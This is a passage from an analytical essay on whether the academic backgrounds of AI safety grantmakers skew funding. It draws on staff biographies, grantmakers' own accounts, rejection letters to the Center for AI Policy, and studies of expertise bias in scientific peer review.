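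Green-Lowe cared about this gap because of how mainstream funders reach decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants received the scoring criteria in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure, and every applicant's total became public. He argued that staff could depart from the scores but should have to explain why. He thought that without such a procedure, grantmakers would drift towards projects that felt comfortable.

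Written criteria could especially help fields that grantmakers don't know well. A grantmaker who has to say beforehand what a good lobbying group would achieve can't as easily reject one because its work seems vague. But a former researcher choosing the criteria might award points for publications and none for knowing the right committee staff. Green-Lowe saw the same weakness in the Long-Term Future Fund's system, in which managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, at one time 2.9. He called this a step in the right direction, but pointed out that putting a number on an overall impression doesn't remove any bias in it.

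Experience at a mainstream foundation is also a poor measure of how many disciplines a grantmaker knows. Someone who has awarded grants for rural schools may know a lot about budgets and performance targets but no more about tort law than a computer scientist does. The second census therefore supports a complaint about method, but it provides little evidence about whether the wrong disciplines receive the money.

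### Degrees and earlier jobs

Neither census sorted staff by what they had studied. For Coefficient Giving, the funder whose staff matter most, biographies on its website provide some of this information.

Open Philanthropy's early hires for AI work had mostly technical training. Ajeya Cotra, who joined as a research analyst in 2016 and later led the technical safety programme, has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, according to METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra now works. In 2018 Open Philanthropy hired another research analyst from a doctoral programme in applied mathematics. In *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*, Romero (2021) introduced a program associate for AI who had studied computer science, worked as a software engineer and trader, and then done research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A second program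 associate, who made grants to build the effective altruism community, had studied computer science and creative writing. The assistant supporting AI governance had a degree in government and Middle Eastern studies.

Open Philanthropy had recruited differently for some other causes. *New Team Members*, one of its early announcements, reported that its new head of biosecurity came from the US Department of Defense, where she had overseen work on reducing weapons threats. Its new scientific adviser had been a professor at three universities. The organisation could evidently attract established specialists when it looked for them, but AI safety had fewer of them because the field had few professionals of any kind in 2016.

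By 2026 the mix was broader. Sixteen biographies cover people in Coefficient's technical safety, governance, special projects and capacity-building teams, including two in operational or chief-of-staff roles. Sorted by the most relevant degree, they divide as follows:

| Subject | People |
|---|---|
| Economics, public policy, international affairs, or philosophy, politics and economics | 8 |
| Computer science, mathematics, physics or statistics | 3 |
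| Mathematics with philosophy | 2 |
| Neuroscience | 1 |
| English literature | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

Half of these sixteen people have a degree in social science or policy, which doesn't fit well with the description of the staff as computer scientists and philosophers. None of them lists a degree in law or history. The sample leaves out several senior people, and half of those in it joined after Green-Lowe's first census, so it can't show what backgrounds the staff had at the time of that census.

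The technical programme's two directors, Peter Favaloro and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, both have postgraduate degrees in economics, but they fund machine learning research. This conflicts with the simplest form of the expertise argument, that grantmakers fund the subjects they studied. The organisation's decision to have a technical research programme probably does more to determine the subject of its grants than the directors' training does. Their training could still affect which machine learning projects they choose, although they can also consult colleagues with more technical backgrounds.

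Seven of the sixteen staff came mainly from research, and three from government, political campaigns or public communications. The background they most often share is earlier work or research in AI safety or on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which nine of them had done. Those nine include a physicist, a neuroscientist and graduates in philosophy, politics and economics. People with different degrees can pick up the same assumptions in such a small field about which problems matter and which projects look promising. If they do, a funder would gain less independent judgement by hiring an economist from an AI safety organisation than by hiring one from a finance ministry.

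Coefficient's hiring process may encourage this. Open Philanthropy said it relied more on anonymously marked work tests than on experience. This should help people with unusual careers, and the organisation's examples include a lawyer with no background in philanthropy and a former pedicab driver who joined the finance team. But existing staff decide what counts as a good answer. An employee who had marked some of the tests recalled learning that good judgement and strong writing were common among the staff. Both are valuable in a grantmaker, but a test of written analysis is more likely to favour a researcher than an organiser who is good at persuading people in person.

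Less information is available about staff at the smaller funders. Longview Philanthropy's managing director, whose responsibilities include AI grantmaking, previously worked at the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation, and interned for a member of Congress. According to Longview, the chief of staff of its AI programme has one degree in philosophy, politics and economics and another in economics, and did research at the Centre for the Governance of AI. An old description of the Long-Term Future Fund on Manifund, a website for funding projects, identifies its team only as technical and policy researchers. These backgrounds fit Green-Lowe's finding that researchers predominate, but they also show that many of them study society and government rather than computers.

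### Who remains uncounted

Green-Lowe did not try to identify the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, so his totals omit some of the people with the most direct influence over that fund's grants. He also left out the outside experts whom grantmakers consult, because he thought that many were too junior and that staff could easily ignore them. The totals exclude donors too, although one of them, Jaan Tallinn, decides how much weight to give each recommender's judgement.

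The five funders also no longer make up the whole field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, includes a newer scheme that was expected to distribute around $20 million in its first round on the advice of part-time evaluators. It also covers a science foundation, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, that supports academic research on AI safety. The people who evaluate proposals for that foundation may come from quite different careers.

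Neither census records who investigated which application, so neither links a grantmaker's background to their recommendations. This is the most useful missing information, because with it a researcher could compare what an economist and a computer scientist at the same funder recommended from similar sets of proposals, under the same strategy and budget.

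## What grantmakers say about their own decisions

Several AI safety grantmakers have publicly described how they and their colleagues made decisions. Their fullest accounts concern technical research, the field that critics expect them to understand and favour. They say that staff often lacked confidence in judging technical proposals and did not fund them generously, contrary to what would be expected if expertise decided where the money goes.

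### Judging researchers instead of research

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years before she made a grant, writing long reports on when powerful AI might arrive and how it could go wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, she recalled that most technical grants between 2015 and 2022 had depended on whether the applicant was a "cool researcher" who cared about AI safety. She thought this was reasonable, but it had put her off grantmaking. She wanted an explanation of how a line of research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), would produce a useful technique, and how that technique would help stop AI systems from taking control.

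Cotra was not on the technical team in those years, so this is a colleague's impression of how it worked. If she is right, staff with technical training mostly used it to judge people, not research plans. Their training would still have mattered, because someone from machine learning knows whose work other researchers there admire, but usually doesn't know which liability scholars other lawyers admire. Asking whether applicants care about AI safety also favours those who already know people in the field. Judging applicants in these ways could favour some disciplines even if nobody read the proposals closely. That would also be easier to correct than ignorance of a whole subject, since a funder can find out whom lawyers respect without learning law.

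Cotra began making grants after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Foundation had promised money to hundreds of people who now would not receive it or feared having to give it back. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding, and Cotra helped handle the applications. She made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, many of them to academics working on interpretability or on making models harder to fool. She considered the grants reasonable bets, but she didn't have time to look into any of them in depth, so she could apply only a little of what she knew about AI risk, even though she thought about it for a living.

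By 2023, everyone who had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants had left, some for the FTX Foundation before it failed. Cotra took over the portfolio late that year.

### Depth against volume

Cotra wanted to be able to defend each line of research she funded. If a sceptic said interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted a better answer than the general principle that funders should support a range of things.

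She also explained why her colleagues preferred to work differently. Forming a view of one research area takes months of reading and conversation, during which little money goes out. Reasonable people still disagree afterwards, so the funder will probably spread its money across several approaches anyway. It could save time by doing so from the start and relying on advisers. Cotra sympathised with this reasoning, but in her experience studying an area changed the details of her decisions and let her work with researchers to find the best version of an idea.

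She compromised by deciding fairly quickly on renewals and on people who approached her, based on whether they shared the goal of preventing an AI takeover and had a good research record. She kept the deeper work for a few projects, mainly a programme to fund tests of AI agents. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with far less effort.

This trade-off complicates the usual advice to funders to acquire more expertise. A grantmaker who knows one area deeply may make better grants in that area but fund all others less. Hiring several such people would reduce a disciplinary skew only if they knew different fields.

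The decisions of Cotra's superiors also fit the expertise argument badly. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, had run the AI team and liked to argue with her about the substance of her work. After he left, the remaining leaders knew less about AI. Cotra wrote them a long memo proposing that the organisation form its own views on technical research. She hoped they would debate it with her, but they lacked the time and the background. They were somewhat sceptical but let her go ahead. By the expertise argument, leaders who couldn't fully assess the idea should have refused it. However, they had known Cotra for years, and a stranger with an unfamiliar proposal would be unlikely to get the same trust.

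### A shortage of technical grantmakers

On 1 December 2024, Ozzie Gooen, a longtime member of the effective altruism community, complained in the discussion thread *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had given surprisingly little support to technical safety. Gooen guessed that it had one full-time grantmaker for the subject and said it seemed to be doing more for policy and for recruiting people into the field. Another commenter pointed out that training programmes were producing hundreds of would-be researchers, but little funding was available to them.

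Peter Favaloro, who was then setting up a new technical team at Open Philanthropy, replied on 4 December and agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back technical grants too much over the previous year or two. One cause was that technical grantmakers were hard to hire.

The shortage therefore held back the field that staff supposedly favoured. Open Philanthropy's technical team gave $40 million in 2024. Green-Lowe, without citing a source, put the organisation's spending on AI governance at more than $100 million a year in mid-2025. If that figure is roughly right, Open Philanthropy was spending at least twice as much on governance as on technical work. Much of the governance money went to research, so the comparison doesn't rebut his complaint about lobbying, but it is evidence against the idea that staff simply steer money towards computer science.

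Favaloro added that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find few excellent technical projects that were ready to fund. This suggested that the staff shortage was doing less harm than critics feared. The following year, Jake Mendel (2025), in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that Coefficient's technical team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought it was doing about as much good per dollar as before. It was judging its own work, in a post meant to attract applicants, and the field was growing too. Still, such a large and apparently successful expansion so soon after the search makes it harder to believe that the critics' fears were overstated.

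Both reports can be accurate, because Favaloro was describing projects that were ready to fund, while Mendel spent most of the working week getting researchers to propose better ones. One researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 for computing. Over several conversations, Mendel encouraged Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, to consider a more ambitious project. They received a $1 million grant and founded a company that works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should. The startup accelerator Y Combinator later accepted the company.

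Mendel had previously worked on highly theoretical mathematics. A grantmaker without that background might have approved the $10,000 without thinking to suggest a company. Expertise can therefore affect the size and ambition of a grant as well as whether a proposal succeeds. Applicants in fields the grantmaker doesn't know may miss out on larger grants even when their requests are fully funded.

### An admission about expertise

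Mendel also admitted more clearly than any other grantmaker that expertise limits what a funder supports. If Coefficient isn't funding some kind of technical work, Mendel wrote, there is a good chance that staff have had too little time to think about it or "lack the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". Mendel didn't say how often each was the reason.

A colleague at Coefficient replied that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants for interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. This is a guess, but it is close to the comparison needed for the expertise argument, because the strategy, budget and employer were the same and the grants depended on who was there to judge them. The colleague thought there were probably other neglected areas of similar size, which new grantmakers would take on.

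Mendel and the colleague would both count as technical staff in a census, but one couldn't fully replace the other. If differences within AI research affect grants, the difference between AI research and law probably affects them more.

Another commenter, who had recently published a critical post about grantmakers and then spoken with Coefficient three times, thought that most of its staff did not understand the hardest technical parts of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The commenter suggested that staff hadn't learned them because most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, which makes it hard to have a frank general conversation. The commenter added that people who do understand them are often bad at explaining them to staff who are used to experiments.

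This resembles Green-Lowe's complaint, although he was defending lobbying and the commenter was defending theoretical research. Almost anyone whose favourite work goes unfunded can say the funder doesn't understand it, so the complaint is weak evidence by itself. It becomes more credible when grantmakers agree with it, as Mendel and the colleague partly did.

Coefficient's hiring standards help explain the shortage. It looked for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them wanted to stay in research. When it offered Mendel a job in 2024, it had no other candidates left to make an offer to. A commenter described similar difficulties at the Long-Term Future Fund, saying that few capable people wanted the job full time, and that part-timers took as long to assess, did a fraction of the work and left sooner. Green-Lowe replied by suggesting that experienced grantmakers from ordinary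 foundations could be hired to examine budgets and plans, while part-time advisers supplied the technical knowledge. The commenter's points answer a general call for more staff, but they don't show that professional grantmakers would be equally hard to recruit.

### Good proposals that nobody had time for

Hazell described the same pressure on Coefficient's governance team. The team regularly rejected proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or left them waiting too long, mostly because it had too few people to evaluate them. It also had many promising ideas for new projects that nobody explored. Hazell found that even a week spent on a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities. If a week is often enough, a shortage of staff time may explain much of what looks like a lack of expertise.

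Hazell didn't say which disciplines the lost proposals came from. But a shortage of time can hurt unfamiliar fields even if staff treat every proposal fairly. Suppose a familiar proposal takes 20 hours to investigate and an unfamiliar one takes 40, because the grantmaker has to learn the subject first. A grantmaker with more good proposals than time should choose those that promise the most good per hour, so the unfamiliar proposal has to promise twice as much good to be worth investigating. Hazell also noted that a project's strength may be obvious to a specialist but not to the busy chief executive who has to approve it.

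When Coefficient Giving opened its request for proposals on AI governance, it hoped to accept applications indefinitely but warned that it might have to pause if staff could not evaluate them properly. It eventually closed the call to make time for active grantmaking, though Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he would rather have done both. Creating a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or answering an application, but Coefficient chose the slower method because it saw important gaps for which it had not received good applications.

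Some readers doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. One estimated that about 1,400 people worked full time on AI safety and 50 on grantmaking, and said that 28 people per grantmaker did not seem an impossible load. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding was more relevant. Another reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring. Someone replied that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year before. If so, faster decisions may be making their judgement of unfamiliar work even noisier.

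A third reader claimed to be qualified to make grants for enhancing human intelligence, which some people in AI safety consider an important backup plan. This reader asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying to Coefficient and heard nothing back. This is only one person's story, but it shows how a funder might fail to find expertise it lacks when its staff are too busy to look.

Hazell, Mendel and Muehlhauser were all urging people to become grantmakers, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Coefficient's behaviour makes their accounts more believable, because it made a real sacrifice by closing a public call for proposals.

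### Looking for policy work and not finding it

Donors' preferences can limit grants too. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He thought this made little difference. Open Philanthropy could recommend such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few good enough projects in years of searching.

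A critic in the same thread replied that Muehlhauser's team rarely met the people who could do good work of this kind, partly because of choices Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. Muehlhauser asked the critic to send such people to the request for proposals, which was still open.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence here, because staff could find few good projects either because few exist or because they can't recognise them or don't know the people who run them. Favaloro's experience with technical work is a reason for caution, since a larger team soon found a great deal to fund where the earlier search had found little.

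### The refusals to the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe published funders' replies to his group, the Center for AI Policy. These replies are the most detailed public record of how AI safety funders turned down an organisation outside their usual field.

One of the two main reasons Open Philanthropy gave in its final email was that money for lobbying groups was scarce. The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of American nonprofit that may lobby much more freely than a charity but offers donors less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy therefore set an especially high bar for such groups, and several others were also doing good work.

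Open Philanthropy's other reason was its "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes". It found the group's lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. It thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and saw some success in educating policymakers, but noted that an ordinary charity could do this work.

Green-Lowe objected that the email contained no scores, benchmarks or numbers. He had never learned how many meetings with officials or changes to bills Open Philanthropy expected for $2 million. By his reading, the email touched on at most three of the six considerations Open Philanthropy had published for governance grants. He also saw no sign that anyone had compared the group with the research organisations competing for the same money. He wrote that he might have refused the job or run the group differently if he had known the expectations in 2023.

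The scarcity of money for lobbying is a good reason for a higher bar whatever the grantmaker's expertise, because even someone with twenty years in Congress would face the same tax rules and reluctant donors. The scarcity is also consistent with Muehlhauser's remark that money was available for right-of-centre policy work, provided that much of that work was of a kind ordinary charities can do. But Green-Lowe is right that an applicant can't plan for a higher bar without knowing how high it is.

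The doubts about political skill are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy praised the part of the work that most resembled research and doubted the part that depended on persuasion. Someone who understood only research might respond that way, but so might an experienced lobbyist who saw a group with good draft laws and few allies. Open Philanthropy employed at least one person whom Green-Lowe himself considered a political expert, but he didn't report whether she had advised on the decision. Open Philanthropy also admitted that the lobbying record was better than it had expected. It had started out too pessimistic and changed its view after months of correspondence, but not by enough to change the decision.

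Longview gave less detail. It told the group that its work was good, but that there were more promising projects in AI policy than Longview's donors could fund. It had concluded this after investigating several other grants and talking to its most reliable donors, and it was open to recommending the group later. A limited budget is a plausible reason, but Longview could have given it while holding almost any view of the group's quality.

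The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024, explaining that it had too many applications to give feedback. When Green-Lowe asked again a year later, one manager with experience in Washington replied that he didn't know enough about the group to have a strong opinion. Another manager thought the group was blurring the difference between unreliable AI products and AI that might wipe out humanity, and he worried that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe cited three articles in which the group had openly stated its fear of extinction, but he got no direct answer.

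That objection required no special knowledge of lobbying, since the group's statements were public. Expertise might still have changed how much weight the objection received. Green-Lowe defended talking to congressional staff about smaller dangers as well as extinction, and an experienced lobbyist might see that as ordinary coalition-building.

One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund said they were not a Washington insider and were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Another had found more excellent American policy groups than there was money for. The first recommender's comment is direct evidence that someone judging the application lacked expertise, knew it and asked others. Whether that helped depends on who the "DC people" were, because people in the same small field may be rivals for the same grants. Macroscopic Ventures also declined after talking to its advisers,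 and gave no reasons.

If these advisers and recommenders had been talking to one another, or to staff at the larger funders, the five refusals reflected fewer than five independent opinions. One reader of Green-Lowe's posts said he felt unable to judge an advocacy group from outside, so he took its rejection by better-informed funders as a sign that it was weak. This is sensible for one person, but if many people do it, a single funder's mistake can become a consensus.

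Another reader suspected that the real cause was the departure of the group's co-founder, Thomas Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety. He left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the group began. Green-Lowe came to think that funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight, though no funder mentioned it in the replies Green-Lowe published. But if grantmakers judged policy groups the way Cotra remembers them judging technical research, by asking who was involved and whether those people cared about safety, losing a trusted founder would have hurt the group badly.

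Open Philanthropy also left applicants other than advocates unsure of its reasons. Apart Research, a technical AI safety research group, wrote that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years' experience in public advocacy negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks and was then refused without explanation. Open Philanthropy seems to have given poor feedback generally, so the vagueness of its emails to the Center for AI Policy is not a sign of prejudice against lobbyists.

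### Why letters and memories cannot settle motive

Grantmakers have to keep rejection letters polite and leave room for a future relationship, so they may leave out the reason that mattered most. Even an honest letter doesn't show which of several reasons was enough by itself. If Open Philanthropy would have refused the Center for AI Policy just because money was scarce, its view of the group's political skill didn't affect the outcome.

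Grantmakers may not know their own motives either. Green-Lowe made this point by quoting Muehlhauser, who wrote in 2011, long before their disagreement, that people rarely use the slow parts of the mind that handle logic and probability. A grantmaker who used to be a researcher may sincerely believe that a research proposal is stronger when it is only easier to read. An applicant may also sincerely believe that a funder misunderstood a good proposal when the funder correctly identified a weak one. Because the Center for AI Policy has closed, nobody can compare the funders' predictions with what it would have achieved with their money.

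The letters also come from only one side of the process. Nobody has published comparable letters from research groups that the same funders turned down in the same months, or the funders' internal notes on the groups they chose instead. Without these, readers cannot tell whether advocates had to provide more evidence than researchers did.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy had originally planned to publish the grants it decided against, with its reasons, which would have made such comparisons possible. It even published a long assessment of its first two program officers' strengths and weaknesses as job candidates, including the alternatives it had considered. It gave up this degree of openness before AI policy became heated in 2023. The disputes that followed made it more cautious still, because opponents were looking for material to embarrass it and many projects depended on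 its money. Cotra called the old openness "absolutely insane" but still wished for it.

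## Studies of science funding: do reviewers favour their own field?

Public science funders ask scientists to score thousands of proposals a year. Researchers have used these funders' records, and in one case a live grant competition, to test whether reviewers treat work close to their own differently. This evidence is much better than any that exists for AI safety, but reviewers favoured work like their own in some studies and marked it down in others.

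### Harsher marks for familiar work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition for research ideas on endocrine (hormone) diseases at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 proposals, and the best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million in later grants. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's most published scientists as evaluators. About a third had published on these diseases, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to the subject. Each evaluator received a random set of 15 proposals and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

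A librarian tagged each proposal with the keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The researchers then compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's publications to measure how close the proposal was to the evaluator's work.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. After adjusting for each evaluator's overall severity and how well each proposal scored overall, the gap between the closest and most distant pairings was about 0.9 points, a third of the standard deviation of all scores. The effect was steady across the range of distances, and almost every evaluator showed it. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness itself probably caused the difference.

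Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower marks to proposals close to their own field, whereas favouritism would have raised those marks. Rivalry could explain the lower marks, but the effect should then have been strongest for the very closest proposals, or for close proposals that were also novel, and the study found neither pattern. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more in a proposal than other people do, and that most of what only specialists notice is flaws. Any doctor can see why a treatment for diabetes would matter, but it may take a specialist to notice that the experiment won't work.

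This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the proposals' actual quality, so it couldn't show that the specialists were right. One result supports them indirectly. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the scores of the closest specialists instead of everyone's average, the typical proposal moved 32 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50. Some of that movement presumably came from relying on fewer readers. But when the researchers corrected the specialists' scores for personal severity and distance, the two rankings of the best proposals differed more. If the disagreement had been only noise, the correction should have brought them closer together. The specialists may therefore have noticed real differences between strong proposals.

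Boudreau and colleagues also rejected the idea that distance merely adds noise. Noise should have made distant evaluators' scores more scattered without changing the average, but the scores were equally scattered at every distance. This finding is less of a problem for the screening model, in which a grantmaker who knows her limits keeps her estimates of unfamiliar work close to the average. Knowing less makes her impressions more scattered, but her caution makes her estimates less so, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. Noisy judgement still doesn't explain why specialists gave lower scores on average. The model can explain that only if specialists notice faults more readily than merits.

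The experiment also found that evaluators penalised novelty. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores fell by about 2.7 points between the least and the most novel proposals, mostly because of the most novel fifth. Specialists and non-specialists marked novelty down alike. This result is less secure than the one about distance, since nobody can assign novelty at random and highly novel proposals may really be worse on average. If the penalty is a mistake, it matters for AI safety, because a project applying insurance law to AI catastrophes would probably count as novel by such a measure, and a specialist in insurance law might mark it down as much as a computer scientist would.

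### The same pattern when reviewers know the applicant

Real funders usually tell reviewers who the applicant is, so friendship and reputation can affect their judgement. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, checked whether specialists were still harsher under these conditions. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. Two reviewers independently judged each application and rated their own expertise in its subject.

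Reviewers who rated their expertise higher gave worse scores. Across the full range of expertise in the sample, the difference was 0.84 points on a five-point scale, nearly as large as the standard deviation of all scores. But 90 percent of the reviewers placed themselves near the top of the expertise scale, so most differed too little in expertise for a gap that large. Expertise accounted for only a few percent of the variation in scores.

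The 1,450 reviews came from 1,044 people, so most reviewers judged only one or two applications. Gallo and colleagues therefore couldn't easily tell whether knowing a subject makes reviewers harsher or whether self-described experts are harsh about everything. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by having each evaluator score 15 proposals, some closer to their own work than others, so their experiment is better evidence that a proposal's closeness to an evaluator's work lowers its score. Gallo and colleagues mainly show that the pattern can persist when reviewers know whose work they are reading.

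The data from Gallo and colleagues are mixed on whether expertise makes judgement more precise. Specialists' scores varied more than those of less expert reviewers. Gallo and colleagues prefer the simpler of two explanations, that specialists give more poor scores and reviewers disagree more about how bad a poor application is. The other is that people who know less about a subject cautiously avoid extreme marks. If specialists judged quality more precisely, pairs of them should also have agreed more often about which applications deserved funding, but among the top 15 percent of applications, the more expert pairs agreed 33 percent of the time and the less expert pairs 35 percent. Since nearly all the reviewers were specialists of some kind, the comparison may have been too narrow to reveal a difference.

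Scores depended less on how well the reviewer knew the subject when either the reviewer or the applicant was senior. Senior applicants also received better scores overall. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may go by an applicant's record, and that reviewers may forgive a weakness in the plan if they know the applicant.

### Committees that know the applicant's work

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) found that reviewers both favour applicants who work in their own area and judge those applicants' proposals better. The study used almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of 15 to 30 permanent and 10 to 20 temporary members score applications for the NIH's large research grants, and more than 80 percent of applicants fail. Li treated an applicant as working in a reviewer's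 area if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Scientists tend to cite good work, so applicants whom reviewers had cited might have succeeded on merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had citations from the same number of committee members. Some had more of their citations from permanent members, who have more influence than temporary members but similar scientific qualifications. If the applicants were otherwise alike, any difference in their success came from having more influential reviewers who knew their work.

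Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li therefore searched for papers that applicants published on the same subject as their proposal soon after the committee met, and measured the application's quality by how often those papers were later cited.

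Li used a measure of quality to separate knowledge from favouritism. A reviewer who knows the area better should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, whereas a biased reviewer helps both. In a draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality, which is evidence of favouritism. But committees were better at telling good applications from bad ones when at least one permanent member knew the applicant's work. The draft reports that this raised the correlation between quality and funding by over 50 percent, while Gallo and colleagues, citing a later version, give 30 percent.

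The benefit of knowledge was slightly larger than the cost of favouritism. In the draft, treating these applicants as strangers would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published study's figure as around 3 percent. The study's abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs. The balance could easily differ at another funder.

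Even with specialists present, NIH committees responded only weakly to quality as Li measured it. If a quarter of a standard deviation in quality is worth 3.1 percent, a full standard deviation is worth only about 12 percent. This may be partly because citations are a rough measure of the value of research. Citations may also reflect the reviewers' bias, since well-connected scientists can both approve one another's grants and cite one another's papers. Li told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may discourage newcomers from applying, and comparing applicants would not reveal that loss.

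In Li's theoretical model, a committee can't check what a specialist reports, but it knows how much the specialist wants work in that area to succeed. If the bias is small, the advice is still useful. Once the bias passes a certain point, the committee learns nothing from a recommendation and refuses all the work the specialist favours. A program officer who recommends everything in a field could also lose managers' trust in this way.

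### Proposals from another discipline

The reviewers in these three studies all judged biomedical research. *Peer Review of Interdisciplinary Research Proposals* (Porter and Rossini, 1985) looked at fields much further apart, such as when an engineer reviews a sociologist's proposal. It used about 250 reviews of 38 projects that combined several disciplines, all of which the US National Science Foundation had funded. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), reviewers from the lead researcher's own discipline or a similar one gave an average of 1.69, while reviewers from a different discipline gave 2.22. The gap was smaller but still clear when disciplines were grouped only into broad categories such as engineering and social science.

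They thought it reasonable for reviewers to favour familiar work, because reviewers understand the plan better, may know the researchers or their reputation, and feel more secure making a strong recommendation. The first and last reasons fit noisy judgement well, and neither requires reviewers to want their own discipline to win.

Porter and Rossini argued that the effect had to be strong to show up among projects that had all done well enough to win money. But using only funded projects could also have created part of the gap. If the officials who made the final decisions trusted reviewers from a project's own discipline more than the others, projects those reviewers disliked would have been rejected and left out of the sample, while projects that only outsiders disliked would have stayed in. Outsiders would then look harsher in the sample even if they were no harsher overall.

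Bammer's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* describes a larger study from Australia that included proposals that failed. In 2016, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua used more than 18,000 applications to the Australian Research Council to show that interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding than proposals within one discipline. The difference remained after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. This does not prove that reviewers were unfair, because a project that depends on three kinds of expertise may be more likely to fail. Bammer argues that reviewers drawn only from the disciplines are bound to undervalue part of such work, since it also addresses questions that belong to no discipline but matter to the people affected. Much work on AI governance is also interdisciplinary.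 For example, deciding when a company must report a dangerous capability requires technical, legal and political knowledge.

Porter and Rossini warned that the obvious remedy, recruiting one expert for each part of a proposal, could make matters worse, because most of the project would fall outside each expert's field. According to *Beyond blind faith*, experts also often dismiss interdisciplinary work as careless because it uses their discipline's tools without understanding the tools' history or shortcomings. A lawyer might well react this way to an AI researcher's proposal about liability, sometimes with good reason.

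For *Fairness as Appropriateness*, Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009) interviewed 81 panellists from five multidisciplinary fellowship competitions in the social sciences and humanities. Panellists generally thought it fair to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, for example by not criticising a historian for failing to test a hypothesis. The interviews show what panellists considered fair, which may differ from what they did. This rule works only if someone on the panel knows the standards of the proposal's discipline.

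Sharing opinions can also introduce bias. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. If grantmakers react the same way, a specialist who dislikes a proposal will influence them more than one who admires it, and consulting specialists will help unfamiliar fields less than it should.

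### Why the studies disagree

The four studies that compared reviewers at different distances from the work measured closeness in different ways.

| Study | What counted as close | Did reviewers know the applicant's name? | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Similar keywords | No | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's own rating of their expertise | Yes | Lower scores |
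| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | More funding |
| Porter and Rossini | Same or similar discipline | Yes | Higher scores |

Hiding names can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers in the study by Gallo and colleagues knew the names and specialists were still harsher. How each study defined closeness probably matters more. Two scientists can work on the same disease and never cite each other. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually read the applicant's work and found it useful, so Li's measure reflects acquaintance and respect as well as knowledge of the subject. The same reviewer could therefore be generally harsh on proposals in their own subject but favour those from people they know.

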